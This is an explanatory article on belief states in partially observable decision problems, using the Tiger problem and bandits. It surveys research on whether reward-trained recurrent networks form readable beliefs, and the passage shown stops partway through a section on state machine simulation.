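# Why readable beliefs matter for agents that see only part of their world: exploration, transfer and explanation

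## What is a belief, and why does an agent that sees only part of its world need one?

In the theory of decision-making under uncertainty, a belief is a probability distribution over facts that an agent cannot observe directly. A robot lost in an office building might assign a probability of 0.6 to being in one corridor and 0.4 to being in another that looks the same, and those two numbers are its belief about where it is. Karl Johan Åström set out the general framework in 1965. Operations researchers developed it, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it in the 1990s to describe agents that see only part of their world.

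Many of the agents that researchers train today have no explicit belief. They are neural networks that take in a stream of observations and keep whatever internal summary their training produces. Some researchers think that an agent whose summary is a belief that people can read would explore with more purpose, transfer better to new tasks and make its actions easier to explain. Their argument starts from fairly old mathematics, which shows what a belief is for but leaves open whether a trained network needs a readable one.

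### Acting when the state is hidden

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from reward by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time. Usually a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

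The Markov decision process (MDP), the simplest standard model, assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that sees the state can forget everything that came before. In real problems, the agent often cannot see the complete state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of the building but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

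Their model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states $S$, one of which is the true state at each step (the hidden state, since the agent cannot see it);
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$, with observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, the chance of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$;
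- a reward function $R(s, a)$ and the discount factor $\gamma$.

An agent that sees only part of its world needs memory to act well. If the robot in the office building reacts only to its latest observation, it does the same thing at every junction that looks the same, and can go round in circles forever. A little randomness gets it out of the circles, but isn't enough for it to act well. The most complete memory is the history, the full sequence of past observations, actions and rewards, which grows with every step. A belief summarizes what matters in the history, so the agent doesn't have to store the full sequence.

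### How a belief changes

Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent currently gives to state $s$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

(The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1.) The sum on the right is the prediction step. For each possible next state, it adds up the probabilities of reaching it from each starting state, weighted by how probable that starting state was. Multiplying by $O$ is the correction step, which gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely.

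Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; if a wall blocks the move, the agent stays put. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of the three identical squares and moves east. Prediction gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, so correction sets the third probability to zero and rescales the rest to 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although every observation has looked the same.

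The prediction step is easy to forget because it has no effect when the hidden state doesn't change. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out, an omission that gives wrong probabilities whenever an action can change the state.

### Why the belief is enough

A statistic of the history is anything computed from it, such as a count or an average. A sufficient statistic keeps everything needed to act optimally. The belief is sufficient because of the Markov property, which means that the past gives no further information about the future once the present state is known. The agent doesn't know the present state, so the past is useful only as evidence about what that state is, and the belief already contains all of that evidence. The agent never has to go back to the history, because it can update the belief using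 only the old belief, the last action and the new observation.

An agent needs to know more than the most probable state, because that state alone doesn't show how sure the agent should be. An agent that is 55% sure of its location and one that is 99% sure of the same location have the same best guess, but the first should perhaps stop and read a sign.

Because the belief is sufficient, the partially observed problem can be treated as a fully observed one. The agent cannot see the state, but it can always see its own belief, so beliefs can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, called the belief MDP. The reward for an action is the average of $R(s,a)$ over states, weighted by the belief. If the agent's model of the environment is correct, the agent cannot earn reward merely by believing that it is somewhere good, an apparent problem that Kaelbling and colleagues note, because the probabilities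 in its belief are the true ones. This guarantee does not hold if the model is wrong.

The best expected return from a belief, $V^*(b)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $o$. The value of an action is its immediate expected reward plus the discounted value of the beliefs it may lead to. A policy that always picks the maximising action is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected return given the agent's prior and its uncertainty. An agent that could see the hidden state would do at least as well, and often better.

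The second term gives information its value. An action that yields no immediate reward may still be the best choice, because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can act well. An information-gathering action is one that the agent takes to learn about the hidden state, even though it brings less immediate reward. Such actions need no special treatment in this framework, because the equation already accounts for both how each action changes the world and what it reveals.

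### The Tiger problem

The standard small example also comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the treasure's door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the left or the right. In the original, it hears the correct side 85% of the time. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses 80% and a harder 70%. The figures here are based on 80%.

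Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so only the correction step changes the belief. If the first sound comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.50 to 0.80. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and a third to 0.98. A sound from the right cancels one from the left. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other, and not on the order or total number of sounds.

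If the agent is right with probability $p$ about where the tiger is, opening the other door is worth $10p - 100(1-p)$, or $110p - 100$. That is positive only when $p$ exceeds about 0.91. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the game ends when the agent opens a door, and leave out discounting. The values are then:

| Lead | Belief | Open now | Listen again, then act optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
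| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −12 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

At a lead of two, opening the door has an expected payoff of about 3.5, but listening again is better, at 6.4. The next sound agrees with the lead with probability 0.76, which brings the agent to a lead of three, where opening the door has an expected payoff of 8.3. Otherwise the agent falls back to a lead of one, where it keeps listening and can expect 4.5. Weighting these two payoffs by their probabilities and subtracting the penalty for listening gives 6.4. At a lead of three, opening the door is better than listening again, so the agent should open it.

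The 6.4 comes from the chance to listen again after the next sound, which makes listening worthwhile at 0.94. Suppose the agent could listen only once more before it had to open a door. If the sound disagreed with its belief, the belief would drop to 0.80, and the agent would still open the same door. Since the sound could not change its decision, the agent would do better to open the door at once. An agent therefore has to plan over its future beliefs, not just consider whether the next observation will make it more certain.

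Under the best policy, the agent listens nearly five times on average and opens the tiger's door once in 65 games, for an expected total of about 3.5. If it opens a door at a lead of two, it listens two fewer times on average but meets the tiger once in 17 games, and the expected total falls to 0.6. Waiting for a lead of four is too cautious and gives an expected total of 3.0.

The threshold depends on the details of the problem. In the original version, a new tiger is placed at random after each opening, and play continues with later rewards discounted. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is enough at 85% accuracy, while at 65% the agent has to wait for a lead of five. Kuo and colleagues add a version in which the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step. Prediction then lowers a belief of 0.94 to 0.85 before the next sound arrives, and old evidence gradually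 becomes worthless.

### Why larger problems resist exact solution

The belief MDP is hard to solve because it is so large. Even in the Tiger problem, which has only two hidden states, a belief can take any value from 0 to 1. A plan for several steps is a tree that starts with one action and then branches for each possible observation. With three actions and two sounds, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and over 14 million four-step plans. Nearly all of these are useless, and exact algorithms work by discarding them early. Even so, in 1998 the algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

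Faster computers raise that limit but do not remove it. Algorithms can solve fully observed problems in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) showed that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are even less likely than NP-complete ones to have efficient algorithms. Even executing an optimal policy efficiently is probably impossible in general, however much computation went into preparing it. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains intuitively, a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions over it, and a planner may have to search through infinitely many plans before it can tell whether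 a solution exists.

Approximate planners can handle much larger problems than exact ones. Point-based value iteration and SARSOP, for instance, compute values only for a sample of the beliefs the agent can reach, and POMCP simulates possible futures. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that these planners all need the transition and observation probabilities, or at least a simulator. An agent learning an unfamiliar environment starts with neither.

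### An unknown task as a hidden state

An agent may see everything around it but not know the rules of its task, which determine which actions are rewarded and where they lead. This is also a partially observed problem. The hidden state is the task itself, which stays fixed while the agent works on it.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VARIBAD*, set out the formal version, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent starts with a prior over possible reward and transition functions and updates it from experience. Its policy takes both the visible state and the current belief about the task as input. Unlike in the general case, the hidden part never changes, so the belief about the task needs no prediction step. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as far as exploring raises its expected return in the time it has left, so it can be optimal to remain uncertain about parts of the task.

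In the two-armed bandit, the textbook case, each of two levers pays out with its own fixed, unknown probability, and the agent has, say, 40 pulls. If every probability is equally likely at the start, the belief depends only on four counts, the number of pulls and the number of payouts for each lever. The Tiger problem with a single opening has the same form, with just two possible tasks.

Exact planning is infeasible here, as it is elsewhere, and for most interesting tasks the belief update is intractable too. The usual workaround is to train a neural network to learn what to remember.

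### Networks that learn to remember

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a set of internal activations on to the next step. These activations are its memory state. (Much of the literature calls them the network's "hidden state", which invites confusion with the hidden state of the environment.) Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set the two update rules side by side:

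$$h_t = u(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The memory state $h$ and the belief $b$ are each updated from their own previous value, the last action and the new observation, so a recurrent network could carry out the belief update. But training determines the network's update $u$, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that $u$ will match the belief update $f$, which follows from Bayes' rule and a model of the environment.

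In 2016 two groups independently trained such networks on families of tasks. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) draw a task at random, let the agent play several episodes of it, and then draw another. The network receives its observations, actions and rewards, along with a signal that an episode has ended. Its memory state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets for each new task. Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes of a task, which encourages the agent to use the early ones to find out which task it is facing. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, over many tasks. After training the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task only through changes in its activations. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same arrangement, in which the network's dynamics come to implement a second,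 faster learning procedure.

This approach is called black-box meta-RL. It is "meta" because the network learns how to learn, and "black-box" because only reward shapes what the network remembers. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call RL² the first landmark of its class and trace a line of memory-based methods from it to the Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system from DeepMind. Kuo and colleagues still used RL² as their baseline in 2025.

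According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), this kind of training approximates the Bayes-optimal policy if the network is expressive enough and the optimisation finds the global optimum. The original 2016 experiments show how the second condition can fail. On bandits with five levers and 100 pulls, RL² earned 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal when play continues indefinitely with discounting. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, while the Gittins rule earned 463.7. The gap closed when Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins rule's choices, so the network could represent the better policy but had not found it by learning from reward.

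### When is a belief interpretable?

Duan and colleagues reason that an agent trained in this way must act on its belief about which task it is in, since different tasks require different behaviour. This seems right as a claim about behaviour, but it does not establish what form the belief takes inside the network.

An interpretable belief is a representation from which a person can read, by a fixed rule, how probable the agent takes each hidden fact to be. In the Tiger problem, the number 0.94 qualifies, and so does a counter showing "two more on the left", since a lead of $n$ always corresponds to a probability of $4^n/(4^n+1)$. A list of all the sounds so far does not qualify, because a person could use it to work out what the agent should conclude but not what it has concluded.

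Good behaviour does not show that an agent stores a readable belief either. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best Tiger policy can run as a small diagram of nodes and arrows, in which each node names an action and each sound determines which arrow to follow. An agent that tracks its current node acts optimally without storing a probability. Each node in this diagram stands for a range of beliefs, so somebody who knows the diagram can translate the node back into that range. A trained network comes without such a diagram. The RL² agents of Kuo and colleagues have 256 recurrent units, for a problem whose entire belief is one number. Their activations may well contain that number, but they need not be compact, because many different patterns can stand for the same probability, and a person may find no rule for reading it from them.

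## What should a belief do better than a memorised history?

An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can act as well as one that keeps a belief. An agent computes its belief from its history, so the history contains at least as much information. Chattopadhayay and Halder, who argue for explicit beliefs, grant that a policy based on histories can express anything that a policy based on beliefs can. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) states that compression is optional.

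The case for beliefs has to rest on the information they leave out. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only what the agent needs, so histories with the same implications lead to the same summary. Kuo and colleagues suspect that agents without a minimal summary are harder to interpret, generalise less well and struggle to learn complicated exploration.

### Counting histories

In the two-armed bandit with win-or-lose payouts, each pull has four possible results, since the agent can pull either lever and win or lose. After 40 pulls there are $4^{40}$ possible histories, or about $10^{24}$. But the belief depends only on the number of wins and losses on each lever. These four counts add up to 40, so they can take only $\binom{43}{3} = 12{,}341$ combinations of values. On average, each combination corresponds to about $10^{20}$ histories.

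The counts contain the same information as the belief. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, then after $s$ wins and $f$ losses the belief about a lever is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. Its mean, $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, is the chance of winning on the next pull. Different counts give different distributions, so merging any two of the 12,341 sets of counts would lose part of the belief.

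This makes planning much easier. An agent that plans over whole histories must search a tree that branches four ways at every pull, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes that keeping the full history gives no tractable Bellman equation in general. The counts take only 135,751 values over the whole 40-pull game, which makes exact planning feasible for the two-armed bandit even though it is infeasible for most unknown tasks. In *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Jacko (2019) solved a 60-pull version exactly in about four milliseconds on an ordinary computer, and could store complete solutions for games of up to 1,440 pulls.

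The number of possible histories also matters for learning. If an agent learned the best action separately for each history, then after a billion games it would have seen fewer than one in $10^{15}$ of the possible 40-pull histories, so nearly every late decision would be new to it. These numbers overstate the difficulty for a neural network, which can respond in similar ways to similar histories, but it still has to learn which differences between histories to ignore.

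Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the belief is minimal in the sense that it is the coarsest summary that meets two conditions: the agent can update it without going back to the history, and histories with the same summary give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the next observation. The second condition nearly assumes this result, because it includes the probabilities of the hidden state. An agent that only needs to act well can sometimes use a simpler summary. Before the last pull of the bandit, for instance, it needs to know only which lever has the better chance of winning. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) require only that the summary predict the expected reward and its own next value. The belief meets this weaker requirement, but in some control problems simpler summaries do too.

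### When the order should not matter

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same evidence about the bias, so an agent that keeps a minimal summary ends up in the same internal state after either one. A recurrent network may end up in two different states, and may then have to learn the same prediction separately for each. Two heads and one tail can come in only three orders, but ten heads and ten tails can come in 184,756. Reward alone does not explicitly train a network to merge equivalent states, and both Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues (2025) found signs that trained networks keep more than the minimum.

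The reason why order drops out is simple. Write $M$ for the unknown task and $\tau$ for the experience so far, made up of visible states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$. Then, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *SplAgger*, show from Bayes' rule and the Markov property,

$$P(M \mid \tau) \propto P(M) \prod_t P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M)$$

Each step contributes one factor, and a product is the same in any order. (The agent also needs to know its current visible state, which depends on what happened last.)

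An agent can ignore the order of its observations only if the hidden facts stay fixed. In the Tiger problem with 80% accuracy, hearing left, left, right gives the same belief as hearing right, left, left, which is a probability of 0.80 that the tiger is on the left. If the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 before each sound, the first sequence gives 0.56 and the second 0.84. Recent sounds then count for more, so an agent that ignored their order would lose evidence.

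*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) lists two exceptions to order-independence, such drift and adaptively chosen data, as in a bandit. The second exception doesn't affect a bandit agent's belief about its own levers. The agent's choices depend on the hidden payout probabilities only through what it has already seen, so the choices themselves add no evidence about those probabilities.

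A designer can build order-independence into the memory instead of relying on the network to learn it. Beck and colleagues tried this in 2024 with agents trained from reward alone. On two maze tasks that test long-term memory, a network that averaged its inputs without regard to order learned the optimal policy in the time allowed, while an ordinary recurrent network did not. But another order-independent design failed on the same tasks, and ignoring order lowered the return on a planning game. Their best agent combined recurrent and order-independent memory. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) gets order-independence from an exact Bayesian update.

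### From uncertainty to exploration

Information is worth gathering only if it could change what the agent does later, as the Tiger problem showed. To judge this, an agent needs some measure of its uncertainty, which a belief provides.

Suppose two pulls of the bandit remain. The agent has won once and lost once on the first lever, and has won ten times and lost ten times on the second. Both levers have a 50% chance of winning on the next pull. If the agent tries the first lever and wins, its estimate for that lever rises to 0.60, and if it loses, it can switch to the other. A win on the second lever would raise the estimate only to 0.52. Over the two pulls, the agent can therefore expect 1.05 wins if it starts with the first lever and 1.01 if it starts with the second. An agent that kept only win rates could not tell the levers apart, and one that kept the whole history could do so only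 after learning to extract the counts.

The argument depends on the policy looking ahead. An agent can hold a perfect belief and still explore badly. Chattopadhayay and Halder, for example, give a language model an exact belief, but in the prompt they describe, they ask for the action with the highest expected *immediate* reward. In the Tiger problem with a single opening, an agent that followed this prompt would open a door at a lead of two instead of waiting for a lead of three, and would lose most of its expected total reward.

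### From situations to transfer

If the policy takes a belief as its input, whatever it learns applies to every history that leads to that belief, including histories the agent has never encountered. In the bandit, when the agent learns to act better on one set of counts, it also acts better on those counts when they arise in a different order. This generalisation follows from compactness and concerns new histories within a familiar task.

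Transfer to a new task also requires that the hidden facts mean the same thing in both tasks and that the agent update its belief correctly in the new one. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) call the practical advantage composability. Engineers could replace a robot's camera, or the program that estimates its belief, without changing the policy, because the policy would still receive probabilities over the same facts.

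Suppose two agents have learned to play the Tiger problem well at 80% accuracy and are then moved to a version with 70%. One opens a door at a lead of three, and the other opens a door once its belief reaches 0.98, which amounts to the same rule at 80% accuracy. At 70%, a lead of three means a probability of only 0.93, so the first agent opens too early and has an expected total of −4.4. The second agent, if it knows the new accuracy, waits for a lead of five and has an expected total of −3.7. The best rule is to wait for a lead of four, which gives −2.9. (At this accuracy, even perfect play loses on average.) The belief transfers better than the count, but the threshold should have changed too, because listening is worth less when it is less accurate.

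### From a probability to an explanation

An agent that acts on a belief chooses by combining the probability it assigns to each hidden fact with the value it assigns to each outcome. If people can read both, they can trace a decision to its cause.

Suppose an agent that hears correctly 80% of the time opens the tiger's door. If it gave that door a 0.02 chance of hiding the tiger, and the sounds supported this, it was unlucky. If it gave the door a 0.20 chance, the policy was at fault, because the agent should have kept listening. If it reached 0.02 after a single sound, it updated its belief incorrectly. Gupta and colleagues make the same distinction for investigating failures, between a belief that did not match the true state and a poor decision by the policy. They add that a designer can put limits or penalties directly on uncertainty, or on the probability of a dangerous state.

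The probability explains little about an agent's action without the agent's preferences. At a belief of 0.94, the agent should listen again if the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, but should open the door if the penalty is only 20. The belief we read must also be the one that drives the action. If the policy also takes the history as input, it may respond to something that the belief does not show. Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore hide the history from their language model, which might otherwise act differently on two transcripts that justify the same belief.

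### Having a belief, keeping it compact and making it readable

The three arguments depend on different properties. An agent has a belief if it works out how probable the hidden facts are and acts on the result. The belief is compact if the agent passes on nothing else, so that all histories with the same implications look alike to its policy. It is readable if a person can recover those probabilities from it by a fixed rule. Four bandit agents show how these properties come apart:

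| What the policy receives | Has a belief | Compact | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 pulls in order | Not by itself | No | No |
| All 40 pulls and the four counts | Yes | No | Yes |
| A random code number for each set of counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| The four counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent with random code numbers could learn to explore optimally, and whatever it learned would apply to every order of the same wins and losses. But nobody without the codebook could tell what it believed. (The codes also hide the fact that 10 wins and 11 wins are nearly the same situation.) So exploration and transfer are reasons to have a belief and keep it compact, but only explanation directly requires that people can read it. Readability might still help with exploration and transfer in practice, for example if engineers use it to find and fix a faulty update.

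### The case against

A belief needs a model of how the environment works, and the model may be wrong. An agent that assumes 80% accuracy when the true accuracy is 70% will report 0.98 when it should report 0.93. Sinha and Mahajan argue that exact beliefs are unavailable to an agent still learning its environment, and that even with a good model, updating them can take too much computation for a robot's onboard hardware. They study agents that update a simpler internal state without a model. Gupta and colleagues, who favour beliefs, concede that a belief may also track facts irrelevant to the task.

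Some problems need very little memory. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, analysed problems in which the last few observations reveal the hidden state. They proved that the experience an agent needs grows exponentially with the length of that window, but not with the length of the task. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, replaced the window with running averages of past observations that give older observations less weight. In certain environments, agents can learn from far less experience with these averages than with a window. The averages are compact but are not probabilities, so an agent can get some of the benefit of compression without a belief.

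An agent with enough memory and training can reach the same return as one with a compact belief. Beck and colleagues noted in 2024 that black-box agents had often outperformed agents designed to infer the task explicitly. Kuo and colleagues' black-box agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on most of the tasks in their 2025 study. Equal scores on familiar tasks don't refute the argument for beliefs, because the differences it implies are mainly in how much experience an agent needs and how it copes when the task changes.

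## Do agents trained only on reward form beliefs, and how can one tell?

An agent's score cannot show whether it has a belief, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. They use tasks small enough that they can compute the correct belief with Bayes' rule and compare it with the network's memory state. The memory states of networks trained only on reward usually carry information about the correct belief, but so would an ordered list of every observation and action. If a network that only stored this list would pass a test, then passing that test does not show that an agent has a belief.

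### Information shared by the memory state and the belief

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit is worth the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For a memory state $h$ and a belief $b$, it is

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

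The fraction compares how often a memory state and a belief occur together to how often they would by chance. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it detects any kind of dependence, however complex.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a network with many activations, so in 2022 Lambrechts and colleagues estimated it with a second network, which we can call the critic. The critic receives pairs of a memory state and a belief. Some pairs come from the same moment of the same episode, and others are mismatched. Training pushes the critic to give high scores $T$ to the real pairs and low scores to the mismatched ones. Its scores then give a lower bound:

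$$I(h;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

(With natural logarithms, dividing the result by 0.69 converts it to bits.) If the memory state carries no information about the belief, the critic cannot distinguish the pairs and the bound stays at zero. A poor critic makes the estimate too low, so the method should not overestimate the information, apart from sampling error.

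Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks with five designs of memory cell, including the widely used LSTM and GRU. They used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return that will follow each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They did not train the networks to represent beliefs. In the T-Maze, the agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. It receives a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall. In a stochastic version, each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3. In the Mountain Hike, the agent walks towards a summit and observes only its altitude, with noise. In a harder version, it also can't observe which way it is facing.

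Information and return rose together during training in all five tasks:

| Task | Correlation of information with return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Some of this correlation would appear even if neither quantity depended on the other, because both rise during training. Comparing designs gives better evidence. At the same stage of training, designs with higher returns tended to have more information about the belief, and the LSTM lagged on both measures in the mazes. In the 100-step maze, one design overtook another in return after about 2,000 episodes and also overtook it in information.

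In the two deterministic mazes, no network reached the best return with less than about 5 bits. In the stochastic maze, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits. The maximum in the 50-step maze was 6.67 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 102. An agent that follows the optimal policy there always knows where it is and spends equal time in each of 102 states (51 positions for each of two possible treasure locations). The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, so the estimator seems to lose little.

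The 5 bits are more than the task requires, because the agent needs to carry only one bit down the corridor, namely which way to turn. The 51 positions account for the other 5.67 bits. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot where the treasure was would therefore exceed the threshold and still have to guess at the junction. Successful networks probably track position so closely because of how they are trained. Q-learning requires an estimate of the return, which depends on how far away the treasure is because each step of delay discounts the reward by 2%. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating returns generally takes a richer summary than acting optimally does.

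The recorder would get the highest possible score on this test, because its memory state determines the history, the history determines the belief, and mutual information doesn't measure how hard the belief is to extract. Some other results count against the idea that the networks were mere recorders. In particular, the networks lost information about irrelevant facts as training went on. Their information about relevant facts also held up reasonably well on histories produced by other policies.

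### Probes and the reservoir effect

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's memory state. A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so it succeeds only if the memory state encodes the quantity in a fairly simple form. This makes it a stricter test than mutual information.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, applied linear probes to networks that had learned to predict reward. Their tasks come from research on dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In earlier experiments with mice, this activity looked like what one would expect if the animal kept a belief. Hennig and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would produce the same signals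 without being trained to form a belief.

In the first pair of tasks, a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version the reward always comes. In the other, 10% of trials have no reward, and the mouse gets no signal of which trials these are. The longer it waits, the more it should suspect an omission. By the time half of all rewards would have arrived, the probability of an omission has risen from 0.10 to 0.18, and after 2.8 seconds it is 1. Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds, which gave 25 hidden states, so the correct belief consists of 25 probabilities.

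For each version, 12 networks of 50 units each learned to predict a single number, the discounted return. After training, their prediction errors were almost identical to those of a model that computed the belief explicitly. The networks chose no actions, so the experiment tests learning from reward but not learning a policy.

The researchers then fitted a linear probe for the 25 probabilities and measured R², the share of the variation in the beliefs that the probe could explain on new trials. R² was 0.61 for the version without omissions and 0.67 for the version with them, up from 0.38 and 0.41 before training. Learning to predict one number therefore made the memory state more informative about all 25 probabilities, although the untrained networks already reached about three fifths of the final score.

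In the reservoir effect, an untrained recurrent network retains information about its past inputs. Its connections are random, and each input disturbs its activations for some time. The activations at any moment therefore depend on which inputs arrived and when. Two different histories nearly always leave different patterns, so the network comes close to recording its whole history. A probe can learn which patterns go with which beliefs, but the probe is then doing the inference that one might credit to the network. Engineers use this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network unchanged and train only a readout on top. When Hennig and colleagues did this with a suitable strength of random connections, the readout predicted reward nearly as well as a fully trained network, and a linear probe could recover the beliefs.

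A probe's score means little unless it is compared with an untrained network's score. Even then, a higher score might only mean that training had made the network better at retaining past inputs. Hennig and colleagues found that the way activity changes over time separated trained from untrained networks more reliably. They let each network settle, gave it an odour or a reward, and counted the steps until its activity returned to the resting pattern. If no reward follows an odour, a correct belief takes about 14 steps to return to "between trials", because that is the longest possible wait. After a reward, it takes about 10. The odour's effect lasted longer than the reward's in every trained network, but not in the untrained ones. The best of the random networks took around 200 steps to settle after either. A readout could reproduce the belief from their activity, but they kept old inputs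 long after these had stopped being relevant.

Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, although a linear probe recovered the belief from them much less well than from larger networks. The larger networks had more belief-like memory states but predicted no better, so the task did not require anything like the full belief. Hennig and colleagues suggest that a full belief might be useful to an animal with several goals in the same environment, because the same belief serves all of them.

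They also trained networks on a task in which rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, without telling the networks which kind of block they were in. Between trials, the example network they examined settled near one of two distinct patterns, one for each kind of block. An ideal belief would stay there indefinitely. The network's two patterns eventually merged if no input came, but only after longer gaps than any in training. For gaps within the training range, the network had learned something that behaved like a belief.

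### Translating between two agents' states

An agent that only records its history differs from an agent with a belief in how many internal states it has, and a test that works in only one direction can miss this difference. State machine simulation can be tested in both directions. A state machine has an internal state, a rule for updating it and a rule for producing an output. Recurrent networks with fixed weights and Bayes-optimal agents that keep counts are both state machines. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be matched to a state of the first so that, given the same inputs, matched states always produce the same outputs and update to matched states. If each machine can simulate the other, they carry out the same computation.

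In the earlier example of the coin of unknown bias, after one head and one tail, the Bayes-optimal agent is in a single state, while the recorder is in one of two, depending on the order. The recorder passes the test in one direction, because its states are easy to translate into counts, but it fails in the other, because the counts do not determine which order occurred.

Mikulik and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in 2020. Exact agreement is too much to ask of a neural network, so they trained a small network $\phi$ to translate the states of a source agent $N$ into those of a target agent $M$. They gave both agents the same inputs and measured two kinds of error:

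$$D_s = \text{mean}\,\big\lVert \phi(s^N_t) - s^M_t \big\rVert^2 \qquad\quad D_o = \text{mean}\; d\big(\text{output}_N(s^N_t),\ \text{output}_M(\phi(s^N_t))\big)$$

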